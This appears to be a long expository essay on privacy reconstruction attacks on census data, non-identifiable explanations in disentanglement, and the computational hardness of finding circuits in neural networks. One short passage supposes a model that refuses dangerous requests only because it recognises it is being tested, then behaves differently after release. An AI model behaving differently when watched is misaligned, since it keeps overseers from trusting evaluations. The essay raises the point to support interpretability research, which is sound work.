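For the whole population, reconstruction is only slightly more accurate than guessing. With the poorer commercial data it is less accurate, at 41.2% compared with 45.9% for guessing. But for the most vulnerable people, guessing is nearly useless and reconstruction is almost always right. This was possible only because these people had answered the census. The attack was correct about 2.3 million of the 3.4 million people in this group.

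In *Response to Hullman's Blog Post*, Ruggles takes the main objection in Jessica Hullman's *Shots taken, shots returned regarding the Census' motivation for using differential privacy* (2021) to be that reconstruction beats chance on blocks with fewer than ten residents. Only 8 million people lived on such blocks. But the later results show a large advantage over chance on bigger blocks too. On blocks of up to 99 residents, reconstruction was right more than half the time for nearly 24 million people who differed from their block's largest group.

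The Bureau's case is therefore convincing for minorities in small communities, though not for most Americans. Even the 95% figure somewhat overstates what an attacker could do, because the team used confidential responses to identify who really differed from their neighbours. An attacker with only public data could find the blocks with one solution, but couldn't make that check. There is no documented case of an outsider identifying someone this way, and many people wouldn't mind a stranger learning their race. Abowd and colleagues reply that a larger attack could reveal more sensitive facts, such as whether a child is adopted or a household has more people than its lease allows.

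### The 2020 census and the ban on noise

For the 2020 census, the Bureau added noise to counts at every level from the nation down to the block, except for each state's total population, which it left exact. It then adjusted the results so that they added up and contained no negative numbers. In the data for drawing voting districts, it set ε at about 17 for the tables about people, under a slightly relaxed form of the definition. Since e<sup>17</sup> is about 24 million, the formal guarantee is very weak, and repeating the attack gives better evidence of protection.

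Abowd and colleagues did this by running the new system on the 2010 responses. The attack was right about the most vulnerable people only 21.8% of the time, about as often as guessing in proportion. Swapping half of all households instead left the attack right 77.9% of the time and made most statistics much less accurate than the new system did. The 1980 census rules for withholding figures would have removed up to 87.7% of the block-level tables that states need to draw districts. These comparisons favour the new system, but they test only the team's own attack.

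Many users feared that the noise would make the data useless. Alabama sued, but the case was dropped, and states drew their maps from the noisy figures, according to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026).

On June 4, 2026, the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) banned "noise infusion" in all new statistics from the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The agencies must instead make figures less detailed, for example by rounding them or combining groups, and may withhold figures only as a last resort. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that the ban includes swapping and synthetic data. The Bureau plans to release trial data for the 2030 census in mid-2027 and to move its largest annual survey, the American Community Survey, to the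 new policy by 2029. *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026), from the data users' association APDU, reports that the survey has been delayed indefinitely.

The department says noise undermined confidence in its statistics. The Bureau of Economic Analysis had been about to adopt noise, and now says its new rounding and grouping methods let it publish more data while protecting companies. Census data are harder to protect because they describe many small groups. Abowd told NPR, in a report carried by Michigan Public, that most mapmakers would probably find the coarser figures unusable. Census Bureau officials conceded in August that they would have to stop publishing some data, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026).

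The ban doesn't contradict the theorem, because an agency can protect people without random noise by publishing far fewer figures or much rougher ones. But Desfontaines, in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, is right that the trade-off between privacy and detail remains. If the Bureau published as much detail as in 2010 with only light rounding, it would again be underestimating what the theorem rules out.

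### What persuaded the Bureau

The theorem alone did not change the census. It was seven years old by the 2010 census, which still relied on the old protections. Abowd took it seriously before the experiment was complete, so it mattered that the Bureau had put someone who knew the theory in charge of its science. But the experiment showed whether these tables revealed the people counted in them, which the theorem had left open. It also gave officials evidence to present in court and to their scientific advisers.

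Theorists may need to provide similar demonstrations in other fields where practitioners have been slow to act on negative theorems, including work on attribution methods. A demonstration works best if it includes a fair comparison from the start. The Bureau's first figures counted many matches that a guesser would also have got right, which gave critics a good reason to dismiss the whole experiment. The comparison with guessing identified a smaller group of people at risk, but gave much stronger evidence that the tables had exposed them.

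## When many explanations fit a model equally well

For most census blocks, only one set of records fitted the published tables, which was bad for privacy. Researchers who want to explain a dataset or a neural network hope for a single explanation that fits, but they often find many that fit equally well. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the evidence and meets the stated criteria. Statisticians showed in the 1990s that one ambitious way of explaining data can't produce identifiable explanations without extra assumptions, but many machine learning researchers paid too little attention to the result for years. Recent experiments on trained networks have found similar problems. How much this matters depends on whether the competing explanations differ on anything we need to know.

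### Why data can't single out their causes

Suppose someone photographs an object thousands of times, varying its size and the brightness of the light independently. Disentanglement is the attempt to recover such separate causes, or factors, from unlabeled pictures. Researchers hoped that a model that separated these factors would be easier to interpret and would need fewer examples to learn new tasks.

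Let s be the size and b the brightness, and suppose that each follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The probability density of a combination is proportional to e<sup>−(s² + b²)/2</sup>, so it depends only on the distance from the centre. If we plot the photographs by size and brightness, they form a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new quantities,

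u = (s + b)/√2 and v = (b − s)/√2,

which are also independent Gaussians with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A photograph with s = 1 and b = 1 has u = 1.41 and v = 0. If only the size changes, to 2, u rises to 2.12 and v falls to −0.71, so both new quantities mix size with brightness. Yet someone who believed that u and v were the true factors could account for every photograph equally well, using a rule for producing pictures that first undoes the rotation. Taking more photographs wouldn't help.

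Statisticians call a model identifiable if different parameter values always produce different distributions of data. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) gives a simple example of a model that isn't identifiable. A program draws a number from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports "heads" if the number is at least zero. The probability of heads depends only on μ/σ, so a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives the same probability of heads as a mean of 10 with a standard deviation of 20.

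The problem mostly disappears if the factors aren't Gaussian and the data are a linear mixture of them. If size and brightness are equally likely to take any value between two limits, the cloud is a square, and relative to the rotated axes it becomes a diamond. At the tip of the diamond, where u is largest, v has to be zero, so u and v are no longer independent. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this dependence to recover the original factors, apart from their order, scale and sign.

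### The theorem of 1999

Photographs are not linear mixtures of size and brightness. In *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) proved that if the mixing can be any function, there are always infinitely many solutions. In *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Principled Disentanglement in Unsupervised Deep Learning*, Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Morioka (2023) trace the construction of these solutions to work by Darmois in the 1950s.

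For example, we can replace each person's height with its percentile in the population, and their weight with its percentile among people of the same height. At every height, the second number is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, so it is independent of the first. If we start with weight instead, we get a different independent pair. Neither pair necessarily reflects what makes people tall or heavy. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls this result absurd, because it lets us treat any measurement as one of the underlying factors.

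The theorem assumes that the mixing is unrestricted and that the data points are independent draws from one distribution. Specialists in ICA took it seriously but kept working on nonlinear mixtures. From 2000 the European Community funded a 41-month project that included work on them. The project's report, *Separation methods for nonlinear mixtures* by Jutten, Karhunen and colleagues (2003), acknowledges "severe indeterminacies". It recommends regularisation, which means favouring some solutions, such as smooth ones, over others.

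Many machine learning researchers were less careful, and in the 2010s they mostly based disentanglement on the variational autoencoder (VAE), in which one network compresses each picture into a few numbers and another reconstructs the picture from them. Training pushes these numbers towards independent Gaussians of equal spread, which again form a round cloud. Hyvärinen and colleagues therefore doubt that VAEs and most of their variants are suitable for disentanglement. They think that a VAE can find the low-dimensional surface the data lie on, but that the individual numbers need not mean anything.

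### Testing 12,600 models

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) brought this problem to the attention of machine learning researchers in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. They proved that for any two or more independent factors z with a probability density, there are infinitely many invertible functions f such that f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, but changing any one factor changes every component of f(z) almost everywhere. They build such a function by converting each factor to a percentile and then to a Gaussian variable, rotating the result, and reversing the first two steps. A method that receives only the pictures generated from the factors cannot tell z from f(z), and if its output is disentangled with respect to one, it is entangled with respect to the other.

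They noted that this was close to the 1999 result and doesn't make disentanglement impossible in practice, because real data may have structure that a method can exploit. To find out whether existing methods exploited such structure, they trained six of them on seven sets of simple images with known true factors. For each method and image set, they used six strengths of regularisation and 50 random seeds, which set the network's starting weights, for a total of 12,600 models.

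The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores, on average. The method and the strength of regularisation together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. A lucky run with a bad setting often beat an unlucky run with a good one, and no measure that could be calculated without labels reliably identified the lucky runs. Using the best setting from one dataset on another did at least as well as a random choice only 59% of the time. Models with higher scores didn't reliably learn new tasks from fewer examples either, although this is weak evidence because the methods rarely disentangled the factors. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, adds that different disentanglement scores don't always agree.

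The theorem left open whether the methods in use had found a way around it. The experiment settled that question, just as the Census Bureau's attack on its own tables had settled a similar one. But all six methods used the same network design, so a different design might have done better.

### Adding information

Locatello and colleagues recommended giving the algorithm more information. With weak supervision, for example, researchers might tell it that a group of pictures share one factor, without giving that factor's value. The order of the data in time can also help, as ICA researchers had already shown. If size varies more in photographs taken in the morning, and brightness more in the afternoon, that difference could help the algorithm separate the two factors.

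| Photographs | Variance of size | Variance of brightness | Covariance of u and v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 4 | 1 | −1.5 |
| Afternoon | 1 | 4 | 1.5 |
| All | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

Over the whole day u and v are uncorrelated, so they could be mistaken for separate factors. Within each half of the day they are correlated, while size and brightness remain independent throughout. Hyvärinen and Hiroshi Morioka used this idea in 2016 in time-contrastive learning, which trains a network to identify which period each data point came from. To do this well, the network must learn how the factors' distributions change over time.

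Later methods replaced time with any auxiliary variable that changes the factors' distributions, such as a class label. Causal representation learning looks for factors that influence one another, and it faces a similar ambiguity. If two Gaussian quantities have a linear relationship, "x causes y" and "y causes x" fit the data equally well. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that the direction can be identified from non-Gaussian data, and that some methods for finding it are versions of ICA. As with Arrow's theorem, researchers made progress by asking which extra assumption or information would be enough to choose between the explanations.

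### Counting the explanations of a small network

Someone studying a trained network seems much better off, because they can read every weight and change any unit to see what happens. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this access is enough to identify a single explanation. The researchers trained networks so small that they could list the candidate explanations and check them one by one.

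Their main example is a network that computes XOR with two hidden layers of three units each. They first looked for circuits that still compute XOR when everything else is removed, and found 85 that do so perfectly. They then tried to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", in a way that matched its activity. Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, or 45,543 in total.

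Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. One way to compute XOR is to work out "A or B" and "not both A and B", then check that both are true. Another is to work out "A but not B" and "B but not A", then check that at least one is true. To test whether a group of units stores "A or B", a researcher can run the network with both inputs off, but replace that group's activity with its activity from a run with only A on. In the first algorithm, this swap makes "A or B" true and leaves "not both A and B" true, so the output should change from 0 to 1. They found 159 ways of matching units to steps that passed every such test, including some for each algorithm.

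The figure of 45,543 probably exaggerates the variety, because a circuit with one redundant unit counts as a new circuit. Also, a network with spare units may really do the same thing in several places. It is more worrying that two different algorithms both got perfect scores.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training a network on more logic gates at once, up to about four, reduced the number, presumably because fewer units were unused. So a network that has to do many things may have fewer competing explanations, though the experiments don't show whether this effect outweighs the effect of size in large language models. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

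### Mapping any algorithm onto any network

The swapping test comes from the theory of causal abstraction. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents the theory as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability, which must avoid "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with a model's internal workings. The test requires a map from the network's activity to the algorithm's variables. Researchers usually use only linear maps, which treat each variable as a set of directions in the space of possible activity, but the theory also allows nonlinear ones.

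Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction the test is uninformative, because any algorithm that solves the task maps perfectly onto any network that solves it. Suppose every input produces a different pattern of activity in each layer. A complicated enough map can then assign to each pattern whatever value the algorithm's variable has for that input. When a researcher changes the variable, the inverse of the map supplies a pattern that makes the network give the output the algorithm requires. The map itself carries out the algorithm's computation, and the network may be computing something different. The proof also assumes that the inputs are countable, that each layer can produce every output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

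The experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that couldn't do the task. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. When the map was flexible, language models with random weights scored 100% on the swapping test for an algorithm that solves this task. Linear maps were more discriminating, and their scores roughly followed the model's progress during training.

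A flexible map did badly when the test sentences contained names absent from its training data. Sutter and colleagues accept that the theorem describes an extreme form of overfitting, and that it doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data or that the map would work on new inputs. Testing on new inputs should therefore expose many empty explanations.

Like the no-free-lunch theorems, the result shows that causal abstraction needs an assumption, in this case about how networks store information. It does not show that the method is uninformative. Linearity is a reasonable assumption for many concepts. But there is evidence that networks store some concepts non-linearly, so a linear map may miss them, and nobody has a principled rule for how flexible the map should be.

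### Do retrained autoencoders find the same features?

A language model's activity at any point is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite this list as a combination of a few items from a much longer dictionary. Researchers call these items features and hope each one corresponds to something a person can name. If a model had one true set of features, autoencoders trained with different random seeds should all find it.

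Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data with different random seeds learn partly different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) counted two features as the same if they pointed in nearly the same direction. Two autoencoders with about 131,000 features each, trained on the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of them. For smaller autoencoders trained on Pythia 160M, the figure was 42%, and across nine runs about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in no other run. Many of these were understandable, such as one for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had reported that training was robust to a change of seed, but it compared only two seeds. The overlap also depends on the autoencoder's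 design, and Paulo and Belrose found more with an older type.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, and the average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Their matching rule was looser, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 30%. Most features reappeared either almost always or almost never. Deleting the stable features harmed the model's predictions much more than deleting the unstable ones, even when they deleted four times as many unstable features to compensate for those being active less often.

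The unstable features also occupied much the same region of the space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that the autoencoders often describe the same region with different axes, as in the example with the round cloud. If so, the region is identifiable even though the individual features aren't. This is only partly reassuring for safety research, because the measurements average over ordinary text and could miss a feature that matters only in rare situations.

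### Different circuits in language models

Researchers can't list every possible circuit in a language model, but they can repeat the search. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used a task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then A B C again, and must produce D. They extracted 75 circuits from five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using common words for some searches and rare ones for others.

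The circuits had different connections, but those found with one kind of word worked well on the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections common to most kinds of word were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same analysis did detect a difference in small transformers that used two separate rules. So these circuits seem to be interchangeable descriptions of a single computation, rather than evidence that the models process rare words in a special way. This is much less troubling than finding two different algorithms would be.

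Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied groups of 12 neurons, small enough to test all 4,096 subsets of each. The questions needed two steps, such as identifying Simba as the main character of *The Lion King* and then arriving at Scar. Copying in the neurons' activity from a question that needed only the first step usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer, in this example Simba. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group had this effect, two subsets with no neurons in common could each produce it alone. This happened mostly when the model was less sure of its original answer, although Yavuz chose the cutoff for "less sure" after seeing some of the results.

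### Does an explanation have to be unique?

One response is that an explanation only has to be useful. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute over interventions that may produce the expected change by activating a normally dormant pathway in the network. Critics said explanations based on such interventions could misrepresent how the network works. Defenders replied that the explanations still let people predict and control its behaviour. Physicists likewise use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

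Explanations can also differ because they describe different levels of detail. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out that accounts in terms of neurons, features and circuits don't exclude one another. But this doesn't answer Méloux and colleagues, who deliberately compared explanations of the same behaviour at the same level.

People who want a single explanation could make the criteria stricter. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one in Méloux and colleagues' experiments, and they ask why one extra unit should disqualify a completely different account. They suggest requiring an explanation to cover all of the network's states and to justify whatever it leaves out. Another option is to require stability. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) repeat the search on many random subsets of the examples and keep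 only the parts that turn up consistently. This guarantees, with high confidence, that changing a few examples won't alter the decisions about those parts. The method filters out parts that depend on the particular examples used, but a different search method might still find another equally stable circuit.

The pragmatic view seems right when the rival explanations agree about every input and intervention that matters, but correctly predicting behaviour in tests doesn't establish that they do. If a model refuses dangerous requests during testing, it may be refusing because it recognised the danger or because it recognised the test, and these explanations predict opposite behaviour after release. Researchers who know that both explanations fit can choose an experiment that distinguishes them.

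Being able to control a model's behavior can mislead too. In another of Yavuz's experiments, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the correct capital city by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activity with values from questions about other countries changed almost nothing, so there was no sign that they carried information about the particular question.

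Someone who wants to remove a dangerous behaviour also needs more than one working explanation of it. Yavuz cites earlier research in which backup components took over when researchers disabled the main ones. If two separate mechanisms can each produce the behaviour, disabling one may leave the behaviour intact, so a safety researcher would ideally find every such mechanism. That is feasible for 12 neurons, but in a large network, finding even one circuit that meets a strict definition can be intractable.

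## The computational hardness of finding circuits and explanations

Theorists have proved that finding the smallest circuit that reproduces a network's behaviour is intractable, even if the network has only a few layers. But the proofs concern the worst case, so they don't show how hard the problem is for the networks people train. They also concern exact questions, and some slightly weaker questions have fast algorithms.

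### Decision trees, linear models and neural networks

People often say that decision trees and linear models are easier to interpret than neural networks. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) turned this into a mathematically testable claim in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*. They counted one type of model as more interpretable than another if questions about its decisions belong to an easier complexity class.

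Suppose a bank uses a linear model that gives an applicant 3 points for a high income, 2 for a permanent job, 1 for savings and 1 for owning a home, and approves a loan at 4 points. One applicant has all four, for a total of 7. Sorting the weights is enough to find both the fewest changes that would reverse the decision and the smallest set of facts that guarantees it. To reverse the decision, we remove the largest contributions first. The total is 4 without the income, which is still enough, and 2 without the job as well, so it takes two changes. The smallest set of facts that guarantees approval is the income and the job, which give 5 points whatever else the application contains.

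Sorting doesn't work for a network with hidden layers, because the effect of one fact can depend on all the others. A network can also encode any logical formula, as in the proof that verification is hard, so questions about it can be as hard to answer as questions about formulas. The table gives Barceló and colleagues' results.

| Question about a decision | Decision trees | Linear models | Multilayer networks |
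|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change to the input that reverses it? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Do these features guarantee it? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of features that guarantees it? | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup>-complete |
| With some features fixed, how many inputs get a "yes"? | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

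Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup> is a class of problems about whether something exists that works in every case. Here the problem is whether a small set of features guarantees the decision for every possible value of the other features. Most theorists believe that the hardest problems in this class are harder than anything in NP, because even checking a proposed answer is hard. They believe #P-complete problems, which involve counting solutions, are harder still.

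The popular view is therefore mostly right, but no type of model is easy to explain in every way. Anyone can follow a decision tree from its root to a leaf and list the features that led to the decision. That list guarantees the decision, but a shorter list might too, and finding the shortest one is NP-complete.

Deeper networks are harder to explain by this measure. All the hardness results in the table already hold for networks with a few layers, so comparing depths requires a finer classification. Barceló and colleagues used one to show that, assuming an unproven conjecture and a limit on the precision of the weights, the smallest-change question is easier for networks with 6 layers than for those with 36. Their definition of interpretability doesn't depend on people, so a decision tree with a million leaves would score well on most of these questions even though nobody could read it.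 They accept that most other definitions do depend on people.

### Circuits in a small network

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines similar questions about a network's neurons instead of its inputs. It defines a circuit as a subset of the neurons, together with the connections among them. A circuit is sufficient if it still gives the network's output when we remove everything else.

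A network with two inputs, x and y, and four hidden neurons can illustrate the main definitions. Neuron A copies x, B copies y, C computes max(0, x + y − 1) and D computes x + y. The output is 1 if the hidden neurons' values add up to at least 1, which happens whenever x or y is on.

| x, y | A | B | C | D | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
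| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

D alone is a sufficient circuit, and so are A and B together. A circuit is minimal if no smaller part of it is sufficient. Both circuits are minimal, because A alone fails when only y is on, and B alone fails when only x is on. But only D is a minimum circuit, meaning one of the smallest possible size.

A quasi-minimal circuit is sufficient and contains at least one known "breaking point", a neuron whose removal makes the circuit fail. The circuit of A, B and C is quasi-minimal, even though C is superfluous. A is a breaking point because removing it gives the wrong output when only x is on.

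The queries so far have been global, meaning the circuit must match the network on every input. In a local query, the circuit has to match it only on one input or a fixed set of inputs. If we test only the input where x and y are both on, C alone is a minimal circuit. Someone who saw only this result might conclude that the network checks whether both x and y are on, when it checks whether at least one is.

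### Why small circuits are hard to find

The hardness proof starts from clique, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a group of people contains, say, four who all know one another. We can build a network with one neuron for each person and one for each pair of acquaintances. The single input switches on every person's neuron. A pair's neuron fires only if both people's neurons do, and the output fires if at least six pairs' neurons fire.

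If the group has at least six pairs of acquaintances, the whole network fires. Suppose we want a sufficient circuit with at most ten hidden neurons. It must contain at least six pairs, which leaves room for at most four people. Four people form only six pairs, so a circuit of this size exists exactly when four people in the group all know one another. A fast way to find small circuits would therefore solve the puzzle quickly.

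This network has only two hidden layers, one input and one output, so making networks shallow doesn't remove the difficulty. Some NP-hard problems become manageable when one quantity is small. One example is finding k people in a group such that every pair of acquaintances includes at least one of them. An algorithm can do this in time proportional to 2<sup>k</sup> times the size of the group, which is fast if k is 10. Theorists believe that no algorithm of this kind exists for clique, and Adolfi and colleagues showed that the same applies to finding circuits, even if the depth, the numbers of inputs and outputs, the weights and the circuit itself are all small. Trying every circuit of ten neurons in a network of 1,000 would take more than 10<sup>23</sup> tests.

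Finding a circuit that matches the model's output on every input (the global problem) is harder than finding one that matches it on a single input (the local problem). The local problem is NP-complete. It is in NP because we can check a proposed circuit by running it on the input and comparing the outputs, so researchers can translate the problem into a SAT formula and use a SAT solver. Checking a circuit on every input may be infeasible, since each extra on-off input variable doubles the number of combinations. The global problem is Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup>-complete, so theorists don't expect an efficient translation into SAT.

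| Question about a network | One input or a fixed set | All inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit of at most u neurons? | NP-complete | Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup>-complete |
| Can removing at most u neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Do at most k neurons include part of every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Does the output survive the removal of any k neurons from a given set? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
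| Find a quasi-minimal sufficient circuit | Polynomial time | Open |

Adolfi and colleagues proved that, under standard conjectures, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest size, or within whatever percentage of it we choose. The problem can therefore remain hard even for a researcher who would accept a slightly larger circuit. Their results for sufficient circuits appear to leave open a looser guarantee, such as a circuit at most three times the smallest size.

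They also rule out efficient algorithms that make mistakes on only a small number of networks. This is much weaker than a result about typical networks, because the number of possible networks grows exponentially with their size. An algorithm could fail on more than a "small number" of them and still be right on almost all networks.

### Queries with fast algorithms, and ACDC

Finding a quasi-minimal circuit for a fixed set of inputs is easy. We put the neurons in any order and imagine removing them one at a time. The whole network gives the right outputs and an empty one counts as a failure, so some single removal must turn success into failure. Binary search finds such a removal quickly. In the small network, suppose the order is D, A, C, B. If we remove D and A, the network fails when only x is on, but if we remove only D, it works. After these two tests, we have the circuit of A, B and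 C, with A as its breaking point. A network with a million neurons would need about 20 tests.

Adolfi and colleagues found a similar algorithm for patching, which replaces neurons' activity with their activity from another run. We can also easily find all the neurons that respond strongly to every example of a concept and weakly to every example without it, because we only need to record their activity. And we can check whether a behaviour persists whichever neurons we remove from a small set by trying every combination, which takes about a million tests for 20 neurons.

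These results may help explain the mixed record of automated circuit discovery (ACDC), which Arthur Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023. ACDC tests a network's components one at a time and removes those that have little effect on the behaviour being studied. It runs in polynomial time, so Adolfi and colleagues think it is unlikely to solve the problems they proved hard. They argue that it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which have some of the same uses as minimal ones. This would explain why ACDC often finds interesting circuits, and why those circuits may include superfluous parts, fail on new inputs or change with the settings.

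The small network also shows that the result can depend on the order of removal. If a method like ACDC removes D first, it can then remove only C, so it ends with A and B. If it removes A, then B and C, it ends with D alone. Both circuits are minimal, although the first is twice as large as the second.

So the theorems better explain why ACDC may miss the smallest circuit than why it leaves in superfluous parts. Finding a minimal circuit (one with no superfluous parts) below a given size is NP-complete, but Adolfi and colleagues list finding one of any size as an open problem.

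### Do the theorems apply to trained networks?

Adolfi and colleagues write that their results "should not paralyze efforts to interpret neural network models." They suggest looking for quantities whose small size in practice makes the problem easier, designing queries that fast algorithms can answer, and studying the structure of trained networks. This is good advice, because several gaps separate their theorems from what interpretability researchers do.

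The proofs use networks built to encode puzzles, and gradient descent may rarely or never produce anything like them. Trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easier to find. For example, they might be redundant, and a search is more likely to succeed if many circuits do the same job. But redundancy would also produce more competing explanations.

The theorems treat each neuron as a separate unit in a plain multilayer network. Transformers contain such networks, so the results are relevant to neuron-level circuits in language models. But many studies of transformers use larger units called attention heads, which move information between words, and the theorems don't directly cover circuits made of these. Even so, the smallest GPT-2 model has 144 attention heads, and nobody could try all 2<sup>144</sup> subsets of them.

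The circuit must also match the network's output exactly, whereas practical methods accept small differences. This gap may matter less than it seems, because the output in the proofs is a single yes or no. A circuit can favour an answer more or less strongly than the network does, as long as it gives the same answer. Adolfi and colleagues leave open whether allowing some wrong outputs would make the problem easier.

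They think experiments agree with their theorems. They cite studies from 2024 in which circuits found by existing methods failed to reproduce the model's behaviour, had unnecessary parts, or worked only on the original test data. From this they infer that worst-case analysis gives a lower bound on how hard the problem is in practice.

A fast method's failure is weak evidence that the problem is hard, because the method may be poor or the network may have no small circuit for that behaviour. A better test would be to run exact solvers on trained networks of increasing size and see whether the time they need grows exponentially. A worst-case theorem also does not give a lower bound for ordinary cases. SAT, for example, is NP-complete, but solvers can handle many large industrial formulas.

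Hardness isn't needed to explain why a circuit fails on new inputs either. Adolfi and colleagues say that the difference between local and global queries partly explains such "interpretability illusions". But even a computer of unlimited speed could choose C alone as the best circuit for the input where x and y are both on, and that circuit would be wrong on the other inputs. Here the researcher tested too few inputs, which a faster search would not fix.

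### Averages, additive models and complete coverage

The difficulty of finding an explanation can depend heavily on how researchers define the problem. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) returns to explanations in terms of input features but replaces guarantees about every input with averages over a fixed dataset. For neural networks, global explanations became tractable while local ones stayed NP-hard, the opposite of the pattern for circuits.

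Suppose a bank rejects only applicants who have debts and no job, and its dataset has one applicant for each of the four combinations. Ann has debts and a job, so the bank approves her loan. Of the four applicants, 75% get the same result as Ann. If we fix the fact that she has debts, only 50% of the matching applicants do, so adding a true fact about Ann makes the explanation worse. But when we average over all four applicants, fixing whether each one has debts raises the share of matching applicants with the same result from 62.5% to 75%.

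Bassan, Huang and Katz proved that fixing another feature can never lower the global average. Removing features one at a time until the average would fall below the target therefore gives a minimal set. This works for any model that runs in polynomial time. The same procedure can fail for a local explanation such as Ann's, because fixing another feature can make a local explanation worse.

"Global" means something weaker here than it does for circuits, because an explanation can have a high average score over a dataset and still fail on rare inputs.

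How hard a model is to explain also depends on its design. In a generalised additive model, each feature contributes separately to the output, so a house price might be one function of the floor area plus another function of the building's age. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, found that these models can still be hard to explain. If every feature has a short list of possible values, we can find in polynomial time the smallest set of features that guarantees a decision, even if each function is a neural network, by trying every value of each feature in turn. If the features can take any value in a range, finding that set is coNP-hard for additive models made of neural networks but stays easy for those made of splines, which are smooth curves joined end to end. So a developer who wants an explainable model has to consider the inputs and the questions as well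 as the type of model.

*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) shows how much a result can change when it must hold for every possible input instead of a test set. In its example, a classifier of handwritten digits received images divided into 16 blocks, each with one of four values. On 510 test images, 11 blocks were enough to preserve all the classifier's answers. Over all 4<sup>16</sup> possible images, about 4.3 billion, the classifier needed 15. For each of the four extra blocks, Simas found two images that differed only in the omitted blocks but got different answers. Most of the 4.3 billion images probably don't look like digits, so 15 blocks may be more than anyone needs in practice, but 11 are too few for a guarantee about every possible image.

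Checking whether a single input is unnecessary is coNP-complete in general. Simas could do it here because the classifier was a decision tree, whose leaves divide all possible images into a manageable number of groups.

### Circuits with proofs

Neural network verifiers allow a compromise between testing a few inputs and covering all of them. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for circuits that provably match a network on every input within a small distance of some chosen images. They joined the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with shared inputs. The verifier α,β-CROWN then tried to prove that the network's outputs and the circuit's never differ by more than a fixed tolerance. The search resembled ACDC, removing one unit at a time, but each removal required a proof instead of a test on samples.

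They ran the search with samples and with proofs on small image classifiers. A unit was a neuron for MNIST and a convolutional filter (a detector for one small visual pattern) for the other datasets. The table gives averages per circuit. The last column shows how many of the circuits found with samples matched the network throughout the region around the images.

| Dataset | Seconds, samples | Seconds, proofs | Units, samples | Units, proofs | Sampled circuits that held (%) |
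|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 0.23 | 2,971 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5 |
| MNIST (digits) | 0.31 | 612 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.11 | 991 | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6 |
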